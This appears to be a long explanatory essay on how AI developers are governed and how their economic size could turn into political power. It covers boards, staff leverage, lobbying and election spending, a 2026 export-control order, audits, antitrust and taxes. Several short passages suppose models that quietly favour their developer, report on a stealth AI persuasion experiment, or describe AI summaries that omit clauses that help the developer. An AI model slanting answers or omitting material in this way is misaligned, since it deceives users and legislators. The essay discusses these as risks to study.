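A director who secretly profits from a company contract breaks the duty of loyalty, and shareholders can sue. But Delaware courts rarely overturn a business decision that informed directors made in good faith. A reckless plan to build a dangerous model could easily pass that test if the board had discussed it properly.

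Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty lets them accept lower profits for the sake of safety but does much less to force them to. Under Delaware law, members of the public who are harmed can't sue the directors over this balance. Only shareholders can, and they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million of its shares. Even an eligible shareholder will usually lose if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that a sensible person could approve.

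Boards can also supervise managers through committees. KSL reports that Anthropic has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that nominates directors. Stock-exchange rules normally require that committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board, which was meant to limit the managers, makes it a "controlled company".

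Investors who can't outvote the founders can still refuse to provide more money. That threat matters to Anthropic because its computing contracts commit it to spending far more than it earns. It matters less since the company went public, because the offering and the sale to business partners left it with about $117 billion after costs.

Lenders and suppliers can attach conditions to their money, whether or not they have votes. Zinner reports that AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in stages, as its chips reached set milestones. Google had offered up to $20 billion of further financing under certain conditions, then bought $10 billion of shares and reduced the offer by the same amount. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers loans to help Anthropic pay for it, and now owns shares. Suppliers also have rights if Anthropic fails to pay its rent.

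Zinner found no evidence that a supplier had used such rights to pressure Anthropic. Still, a company that depends on a few suppliers for its computing has good reason to keep them happy, and Google develops competing models. This pressure would fade if a company became profitable enough to pay for its own data centres. Investors and lenders would therefore have the least influence over the firms that would most need outside checks.

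### Staff who can refuse or leave

Employees have no legal right to run a company, but it can't operate without them. In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. A few resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

Staff had a much larger effect at OpenAI in November 2023. On the 17th, four of the six directors of its non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them. They could legally do this without asking investors or employees. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

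Microsoft then offered Altman a job and said it would hire OpenAI staff who wanted to follow. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. Many employees also had a financial reason to sign, because OpenAI had been preparing a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

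Throughout those five days, the directors still had the legal right to run OpenAI, and the company owned its models. But without its researchers and engineers, it could not have improved those models or even kept its services running reliably. The employees' threat to leave was also credible because Microsoft had the computers and money to hire them all. Employees at a firm with no serious competitors would find such a threat harder to make.

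In the crisis, staff overpowered the board to restore a chief executive it had tried to remove. Staff can therefore protect a leader from oversight as well as resist one. They are a more reliable check against orders that most of them find plainly wrong, since carrying out such orders usually takes many people, any of whom can refuse or warn the public.

An employee walkout would matter much less if AI did most of the work. When people do all the work and 90% of them leave, the company loses about 90% of its output. If AI did 95% of the work, the same walkout would directly remove only 4.5%. It could still be very damaging if the people who left had done something essential, such as maintaining the data centres or fixing the AI's mistakes. They would have leverage until the AI could do those tasks too.

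The company also owns its AI workers. It can copy them, retrain them or shut them down, and they can't leave for a rival. Faithful AI workers would make a large company easier to coordinate, as Wei Dai's argument about AI-run firms suggests, but its leaders would no longer be limited by employees who refuse orders. Developers already train models to decline some harmful requests, and a model that refused to help its own developer break the law might restore part of that limit. This protection would be weak if the same few executives could order a version that didn't refuse, and stronger if changing the model required the agreement of people they don't control.

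Replacing employees with AI could also affect Anthropic's formal voting arrangements. If only current employees can use the Class E votes and the company has just a few dozen human workers, those workers would decide disputes between the founders and the trust.

### What one board can change while rivals exist

Even a board with full control of its company may have little effect on the world if competitors can do whatever it refuses to do. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. He said no incident had prompted the decision. He wanted more time to improve security and alignment, which is how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects.

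Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks.

A simple calculation shows why rivals can make the effect so small. Suppose a dangerous capability arrives when any developer achieves it, and the others keep the same pace when Anthropic waits.

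| Anthropic's lead over the next developer | How much a six-week delay postpones the capability |
|---|---|
| None, or Anthropic is behind | Not at all |
| 3 days | 3 days |
| 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 6 weeks or more | 6 weeks |

Anthropic's continuing research would reduce the effect further, since the company could use what it learned during the delay to train the next model more efficiently. But the number of days leaves out some possible benefits. Six weeks of security work might prevent the theft of a model, and other developers might also decide to wait. If they all did, the table's limit would no longer apply.

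Competition also affects what a board is willing to do. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow the most advanced AI development on its own, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. The delay a month later went slightly beyond that position. Anthropic's directors have unusual legal freedom to give up profit, but during a long pause the company could lose customers and funding for future research, which would leave the directors with less influence over how anyone develops AI.

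If a firm's nearest competitor were two years behind, its board could delay releasing a dangerous capability by a year and still be ahead. If it refused to sell a surveillance system to a government, that government could not buy an equally good one elsewhere. But customers who objected to the firm's conduct would have no comparable alternative either, and if the board released the capability early, it could undo the caution of every other developer.

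## How economic size becomes political power

A board that fully controls a dominant AI company still has to obey laws that other people write. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) argues that the more market power a firm has, the better it can influence those laws and the more it needs to. The danger is that firms use money to get political power and then use that power to make more money, which Zingales calls a "Medici vicious circle" after the banking family that came to rule Florence.

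### Why market power leads to politics

Companies can rarely bribe officials openly, so they often rely on an unspoken promise of a good job later. Only a firm that seems sure to survive can make that promise. Zingales notes that JPMorgan Chase could make it during the financial crisis, while Citigroup could not, because nobody knew whether Citigroup would survive.

A powerful firm also has more to fear from politics. If its profits come mostly from being first or lucky, a government could take them without reducing production much, and voters angry about high prices might demand that it do so. The firm then has good reason to spend part of its profits protecting the rest.

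The East India Company used its wealth to protect its monopoly. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the Company's stockholders bought enough of the new firm's shares to force a merger. The Company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million and regained its monopoly. By Zingales's count, the Company's privilege, originally granted for 15 years, lasted 233 years.

Zingales wants companies to have some part in politics, because a government may seize their property if they are too weak. But companies that are too strong write the rules for themselves. He thinks the United States has kept a fairly good balance by historical standards, but that new technology can upset it, as railways and oil did in the late 1800s.

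Lobbying budgets are a poor measure of this power. In 2014 Google spent $16 million on lobbying, or 0.02% of its $80 billion revenue. Zingales suggests that companies need to spend so little because the public is badly organised, and because officials who want a later career in business avoid offending it without being asked. He would therefore judge a firm's influence by the decisions it gets from government. For example, the Federal Trade Commission dropped a case against Google although its staff had concluded that the company was unlawfully maintaining a monopoly, and Congress extended copyright whenever Mickey Mouse was about to lose protection.

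A very large company can lose political protection that it enjoyed for years. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and a judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Congress did not extend copyright terms again, and Disney's first Mickey Mouse cartoons entered the public domain in 2024.

### What happens after a merger

If Zingales is right, firms should become more active in politics when their market power grows. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) tested this in *Political Power and Market Power* by matching companies involved in American mergers from 1999 to 2017 to records of their federal lobbying and campaign contributions. They added together the merging firms' spending before the merger as well as after it, so that the buyer's sudden growth would not look like an increase in lobbying.

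One of the two designs followed these units over time and controlled for slow-moving trends. Its results could mislead if firms tended to merge just when lobbying was becoming more valuable to them. The other design therefore compared firms that were more and less exposed to merger waves, in which economy-wide conditions cause many mergers at once.

Both designs gave similar results. After an average merger, the firms spent $70,000 to $180,000 more on lobbying every six months, an increase of roughly 15 to 35%. Campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000, and not in every version of the analysis. The increases were larger for bigger companies and for mergers between firms in the same industry. Cowgill and colleagues found little sign that firms had started lobbying early to get their mergers approved.

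Cowgill and colleagues' explanation is that competition reduces the profit that firms gain from a favourable rule. Suppose two rivals each make $16 million a year, and a ban on imports would raise that to $25 million. Each would pay up to $9 million for the ban. In their model of competition, a merged firm in the same market would make $36 million without the ban and $56 million with it, so it would pay up to $20 million, $2 million more than the two rivals combined. It also wouldn't risk paying the full cost while a rival shared the benefit.

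This evidence supports only half of the vicious circle. It shows that concentration leads to more lobbying, but not that lobbying then protects the firm's market power. Cowgill and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani that found no strong relationship between an industry's concentration and the concentration of its lobbying. For the other half, Zingales cites a finding that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied, though those banks may differ from others in many ways.

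The cycle between economic size and political power may also start more slowly among AI developers than among their suppliers. Akimitsu found that the use of frontier models is spread over about a dozen providers, while chip production has severe bottlenecks. Developers that compete for customers may also want different laws, and in 2026 they funded opposing election campaigns.

### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

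Washington lobbyists received a record of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

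AI companies still spend little on lobbying for their size. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Anthropic's spending was 0.017% of its revenue that quarter, almost the same share as Google's in 2014. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company.

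Much more money went into elections. AI companies, their leaders and their investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the November midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Part of it went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

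The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

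| Contest | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | – | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | – | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
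| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future gained little even from the defeat of Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

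This caution can make political money look more effective than it is. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by 4 November. Most of the losing money came from the crypto industry, which spent $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio.

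More money might not have helped the AI networks much. Their $79 million equals about eight and a half hours of Anthropic's sales at its October run rate, so the industry could easily have spent more. Its problem was that voters disliked what it was promoting. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and on the same day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

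The November results may exaggerate the failure. Democrats won control of Congress, so some of the Republicans backed by AI money would probably have lost anyway. Crypto's super PACs did better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of their $48.5 million backed winners. Election results also don't show how many politicians kept quiet about AI because they feared an expensive opponent. White thinks much of these groups' influence comes from that fear, and expects it to shrink now that they have lost so visibly.

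Political money probably works best on questions that few voters follow, such as the wording of a technical standard. AI was one of the most visible subjects of 2026, so it was a hard test of that money's influence. A company that kept its goals out of public view could get more from a few million dollars of lobbying than these networks got from their campaigns.

### Governments that depend on a few firms

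If a few companies account for much of a country's investment, a rule that makes them build less could cause a recession before the next election. Ministers can foresee this, so they may hesitate to restrain those companies even if the companies have never lobbied or threatened them.

Data-centre spending is already large enough to matter politically. Zuckerman, in *AI’s railroad to corruption*, cites the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that American data-centre spending will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year. Railway building accounted for 2.24% of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890. Railway owners could make a farmer's land valuable or worthless by moving a line, and industrialists then often bribed politicians to leave their monopolies alone.

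But a fall in investment might do less damage than it appears to. Suppose AI investment is 5% of GDP and a new law causes firms to halve it, so spending falls by 2.5% of GDP. If 60% of that spending would have gone to imported equipment, domestic output falls by only 1% at first. That would still frighten most governments, but a determined one could survive it. Congress created a railway regulator in 1887, in the middle of the railway boom, although the regulator had little power over prices until 1906.

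Dependence on a service can be especially serious because its owner can withdraw it at once. In 2022 Ukraine's army relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea so that it could attack Russian ships, but Musk refused, so one businessman decided whether a country at war could carry out an operation.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, imagines a scenario in which governments give AI companies special legal treatment because they badly want growth and fear falling behind rivals. The companies use this advantage to buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics, and become partners of the security services. They could then start "the equivalent of national strikes on countries" by cutting off software that a whole economy needs. Carvalho says this outcome depends on how well the leading developers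 are protected from competition.

A government that can switch to another AI supplier is much harder to pressure. In 2026 governments could choose between several good models, although moving a tax agency or an army to a new one might take months. A firm's home government can also command the firm. States took control of factories in the Second World War, and data centres are just as easy to find. A small country that rents all its AI from abroad has nothing to seize, so firms would probably have the most power over foreign governments and the least over their own.

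Akimitsu's work on choke points suggests a further limit on firms' power. At several of the most concentrated steps in the supply chain, such as gallium refining, a state holds the power to cut off supply because it can refuse export licences. Countries that depend on AI may therefore have as much to fear from another government as from a company.

### If workers no longer pay the taxes

Democratic governments are supposed to serve their citizens, and they also have a financial reason to do so. As 80,000 Hours argues, healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, this reason would be much weaker.

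Governments now depend heavily on people's earnings. In the 2024 fiscal year, personal income and payroll taxes brought in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax about a tenth. If a country taxed wages at 30% and profits at 20%, and AI multiplied its profits while wages stayed the same, a larger share of its revenue from these taxes would come from profits.

| | Before AI | After AI |
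|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| Profits | $40 billion | $340 billion |
| Tax on wages | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| Tax on profits | $8 billion | $68 billion |
| Workers' share of tax | 69% | 21% |

If better schools raised wages by 10%, the government would collect another $1.8 billion both before and after the AI expansion. That is 7% of its revenue before AI and only 2% afterwards, but it would pay for the same number of teachers. A smaller share of tax therefore doesn't by itself make citizens worthless to the treasury. Wages would also have to fall, or AI companies would have to offer a much better return on the same public money, for example if a new power station for data centres brought in more tax than a new school.

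Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this problem the "intelligence curse" in their 2025 essays of that name. They compare AI to oil, which can make a government rich without the work or consent of its people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a related process, in which the economy, the state and culture respond to people's wishes partly because they need people to take part. If AI gradually replaces human participation in all three, people could lose influence without anyone planning it or seizing power.

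Carvalho says industrial countries built welfare states to prevent revolutions, at a time when factory owners needed workers. Rulers with AI and robots to work and fight for them would have less reason to pay for public education or a basic income. He compares the change to the fate of the samurai, who lost their status once peasants with modern rifles could defeat them. He calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning it is improbable but would be catastrophic.

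Resource-rich states are the best real comparison, and their record is mixed. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person after it found oil in the 1990s, but most of its people stayed poor, and the same president has ruled since 1979. Norway also became rich from oil and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. Botswana's economy depends largely on diamonds, and its governing party gave up power peacefully when it lost the 2024 election after 58 years in office.

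Political scientists disagree about whether resource wealth makes states less democratic. Michael Ross reported in 2001 that oil wealth tends to have this effect. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found in 2011 that growing dependence on resources did not make them more authoritarian. Timing may explain part of the difference between countries, since Norway had strong democratic institutions long before it found oil in 1969. Most of the leading AI companies are also in an old democracy. However, the comparison with oil may understate the danger, because even an oil state needs people as soldiers, police and clerks, and a government with sufficiently capable AI might not.

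The political influence of pensioners is a good reason to doubt that citizens' power depends so much on the tax they pay. Pensioners usually receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians compete hard for their support because they vote. If elections remain free and people understand what is happening, citizens who pay no tax can still vote a government out.

80,000 Hours doubts that this will be enough, because elections every few years may be too slow if AI changes the economy within months, and lobbying and false information could distort them. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the organization's profile of the problem, described a possible result on its podcast, in which parties use biased AI systems to choose candidates whom big technology companies like. The candidates compete over who will give voters the most generous payments, while a few rich people settle foreign policy and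 investment among themselves. In this scenario, the loss of the tax link matters mainly because the companies can also influence what voters and parties know.

### Influence over what people believe

An AI company could gain political influence by changing the advice its models give. People already ask chatbots about news, money and the law. If millions of them came to rely on one company's models, that company could slightly favour its own interests in each answer, and very few users would notice. 80,000 Hours adds that this could happen without any plan, if a developer failed to check whether training had made its models favour the company.

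In a 2026 experiment, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this kind of quiet influence and found that eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion had little effect on political views.

This is evidence against the most alarming version of the argument, in which a company secretly changes a population's politics through everyday conversations. The effect was probably small because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so there were few chances to influence their views. Open persuasion by AI can have larger effects, but opponents can see and answer it, and journalists can report it. A company would also have to get people to join the conversation, and the effect would have to last until they voted.

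Even a small effect could decide a very close election. If one voter in a hundred switched sides, the gap between two candidates would change by two percentage points. But if only a third of voters used the chatbot and one in a hundred of them switched, the gap would change by about 0.7 points. People can also change their view of one policy without changing their vote, and competing chatbots might push voters in different directions.

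The experiment did not test influence over the people who make decisions. A legislator with one afternoon to understand a bill of several hundred pages may ask an AI system to summarise it. If the summary left out a clause that helped the system's developer, the legislator would have no existing opinion about it to defend and might never learn of the omission. 80,000 Hours also suggests that powerful groups could use AI to target individual members of Congress, offering them tailored arguments and AI help with re-election. Influencing a few hundred legislators would matter more than a small change in public opinion. There is much less evidence on how well such influence would work, and staff could reduce the risk by checking one company's model against another's.

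### Would rule by a few people be worse?

If some combination of money, dependence and persuasion left a small group in charge, that group might abuse its power. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, and no voters or courts could stop them. 80,000 Hours thinks that people willing to seize power are more likely than others to have bad intentions, and that even good rulers would be tempted to break their promises once nobody could punish them.

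A well-meaning ruler could still do great harm by being wrong. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. When many people share power, some can try other ways of living, and their neighbours can see how these turn out. A small group with similar backgrounds would probably test fewer ideas and hear fewer objections.

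AI could also make such rule unusually hard to end. Strikes fail if machines do the work, and soldiers cannot change sides if the army is automated. AI systems might go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. If one group ruled the whole world, it would not have to fear defeat by a better-governed country.

Some people see advantages in concentration. A developer without competitors could take as long as it liked to make its systems safe. If only one organisation had AI that could help design biological weapons, terrorists would find it harder to get that AI. A single world power would have no rival to fight. Great wealth might let rulers make everyone comfortable, and rulers who felt perfectly secure would have less reason to censor or torture.

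The promise of comfort is weak because it depends entirely on the rulers' goodwill. Hadshar points out that rich countries already let people in poor countries starve, although preventing it would cost them little. Secure rulers might also be cruel out of spite or ideology.

The arguments about racing and misuse are more serious. Having fewer actors is safer when any one of them can cause a disaster alone, but more dangerous when others could have stopped a bad decision. For example, if each of five independent developers has a 2% chance of releasing something catastrophic in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is almost 10%. Reducing them to one developer would lower it to 2%. But suppose that each of five leaders independently has a 20% chance of wanting to abuse power, and that any major decision needs three of them. The chance of an abusive majority is then about 6%, compared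 with a 20% chance that a single ruler would want to abuse power.

The race to become a monopoly could also be more dangerous than ordinary competition. Suppose a developer would gain $100 billion by winning and $60 billion by coming second. If skipping a safety test raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points, it gains $4 billion on average. If second place is worth nothing, it gains $10 billion. Zingales similarly compares the industrialists of the late 1800s to athletes, who have more reason to take drugs when the winner gets nearly everything. Any safety benefit from a monopoly would come only after a race in which developers had the strongest reasons to cut corners.

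80,000 Hours finds it unclear whether concentrating power would increase or reduce other AI risks overall. Until that is clearer, the risk that concentration becomes permanent is a good reason to favour shared power. A society with five AI developers can later merge them or close some, but people under a permanent ruler could not choose to go back to five.

A society can limit dangerous technology without giving a few people control of everything. Many countries allow only certain organisations to handle plutonium, without letting those organisations choose the government. Similarly, a small number of closely supervised developers could hold the most dangerous AI systems, while elected officials, courts and independent inspectors jointly decided how the developers could use them. This would keep most of the protection against misuse, but it would work only if the supervisors did not depend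 on the developers for money, advice or future jobs.

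## How governments can restrain these firms or share their gains

Supervisors can stay independent of AI companies only if the government has real power over those companies. A state normally has this power because it controls the police and army, its law creates corporations, and its courts enforce the contracts through which they get paid. An AI developer also needs land, building permits and electricity connections for its data centres, and a government can refuse all of these. It can also require licences, tax profits and, in an emergency, seize property. Most of these powers work only against companies and data centres on the state's own territory.

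### The export-control order of June 2026

In a letter received on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

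Export controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods, such as advanced chips, to rival countries. The US Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce had often used such letters for chip sales to China, but never as broadly as in the Anthropic directive. The directive's legal basis was also uncertain. A model stays on Anthropic's servers when a foreign customer uses it, and the Harvard Law Review says it is unsettled whether the model's reply counts as an export. Export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, so the House had passed a bill in January to extend them to it.

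David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic obeyed the directive but replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find too. About two weeks later, Commerce allowed selected "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

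A single letter therefore forced a company with $11.6 billion of quarterly revenue to withdraw its best products. This is strong evidence that the American government could still restrain AI developers in 2026, but weaker evidence that it could restrain a firm many times larger. Rozenshtein points out that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, and that pressure to settle would grow as the industry did.

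The letter gave power to a few officials and none to the public. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's voluntary process for new models. Ten days before the letter, the president had signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the letter is the kind of compulsory approval that the president's order had ruled out.

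Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and it waited until July for permission to launch more widely. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) warns that officials who choose "trusted partners" in secret could give one political party early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the other. They could also favour a developer in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but the published rules would not prevent them.

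Courts can limit the government's power over AI firms. In February the government tried to punish Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A judge temporarily blocked those sanctions, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model quickly, but it wants Congress to make that power temporary, require disclosure, guarantee access to the courts and perhaps give itself the power to overrule the president.

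### Approval before release and outside audits

A public approval process would apply the same rules to every developer, but the United States has so far relied mostly on promises. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

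In December the companies added deadlines, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

An auditor paid by the company it inspects may avoid criticizing that company for fear of losing its business. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, while earning more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. A regulator could reduce this conflict by choosing the auditor and paying it from a fee on all AI developers.

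Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
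| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, so a company could not avoid review by not releasing its best system. It is the only one of the three bills that would let officials directly limit the pace of AI development. The other two would control what a developer sells, which would not necessarily slow its growth.

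Governments need enough skilled staff to do any of this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that an approval requirement is only as strong as the agency's ability to keep up with new models. It suggests that, because there are roughly five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

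Requiring approval can also protect the largest firms from competition. If approval costs $50 million per model, Halden pays 0.05% of its $100 billion revenue, while a startup with $100 million of revenue pays half. A law could exempt developers below a certain amount of training compute, although a small developer might then release a dangerous model without review.

### Antitrust

American antitrust law allows a company to be large, and even to have a monopoly, as long as it does not gain or keep that monopoly by unfair means. It also forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition and agreements between competitors that restrain trade.

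A court that finds an illegal monopoly can break up the company, but judges rarely do so. The search case against Google took almost five years to reach a decision on remedies. In September 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and told it to share some search data with competitors instead. A case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp also took almost five years. Meta won, largely because the judge thought it now faced serious competition from apps such as TikTok.

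Breaking up an AI developer might not reduce its owners' share of the economy for long. Suppose a court splits a developer with 10% of world output into two equal companies, and both keep tripling every year while the rest of the economy grows 3%. Within about eight months, each company would be as large relative to the rest of the economy as the original firm was. The break-up would help only if competition lowered the companies' prices and profits, or if having two boards instead of one prevented abuses of power.

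Breaking up an AI firm could also reduce output, if Epoch AI is right about increasing returns to compute. A court could avoid much of that loss by separating layers of the business, for example by making Google sell its cloud division but letting it keep its AI research intact. Customers could then rent computers from a company that did not compete with them.

Merger control works faster because large deals need clearance before they close. When Nvidia tried to buy the chip designer Arm, the Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021, and Nvidia dropped the deal about two months later. Merger control could stop a leading developer from buying suppliers that its rivals need. But it does not restrain a firm that grows by selling more, and companies can sometimes avoid it by hiring a startup's staff and licensing its technology, much as Microsoft did with Inflection AI.

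Antitrust law can also make it harder for AI companies to restrain themselves. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies in California, arguing that an agreement to improve products more slowly makes a paid subscription less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

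*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. But developers say they can't do this safely while rivals keep going. The complaint itself cites a July statement by senior employees describing intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety discussions, but OpenAI's Sam Altman saw no need to wait for one.

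The plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public statements of support may not be enough. Still, their main concern is reasonable, because competitors allowed to decide together how fast to improve their products could also use safety as a pretext to protect their profits. A law that set the same pace for everyone would avoid the problem, and the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for one.

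### Taxes on profit and capital

A government can tax a company's profits without breaking it up. A 40% tax on Halden's $20 billion profit would raise $8 billion a year, which the state could spend on schools or pay out to citizens. The tax would not reduce the chief executive's control over what Halden's models do.

An ordinary profit tax may also raise little from a company while it is growing fastest. Since 2025, American firms have generally been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. If Halden spent its whole profit on chips, it could owe almost nothing. The government would collect much more later if Halden stopped expanding and kept the money.

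Governments could collect a tax on the value of capital before a firm earns the profits its investors expect. But a yearly tax of 2% on Halden's market capitalisation of $800 billion would cost it $16 billion, or four-fifths of its profit. Halden might have to sell shares to pay. If investors turned out to be too optimistic, it would have paid tax on profits it never made.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that taxing capital would become essential if machines replaced most workers, because nearly all income would go to the owners of machines. It would also become harder, because companies that now accept some taxes to stay near skilled people could instead put robots and chips anywhere with electricity. If a data centre earns 12% a year before tax, its owner keeps 7.2% in a country that taxes the income at 40% and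 10.8% in one that taxes it at 10%. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries would need an international agreement to keep capital from moving to wherever taxes were lowest.

International tax agreements are possible but fragile. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies. In January 2026, after pressure from the United States, they exempted American-owned groups from the agreement's main cross-border rules. Most leading AI developers are American, so the exemption made the agreement much less effective at taxing them.

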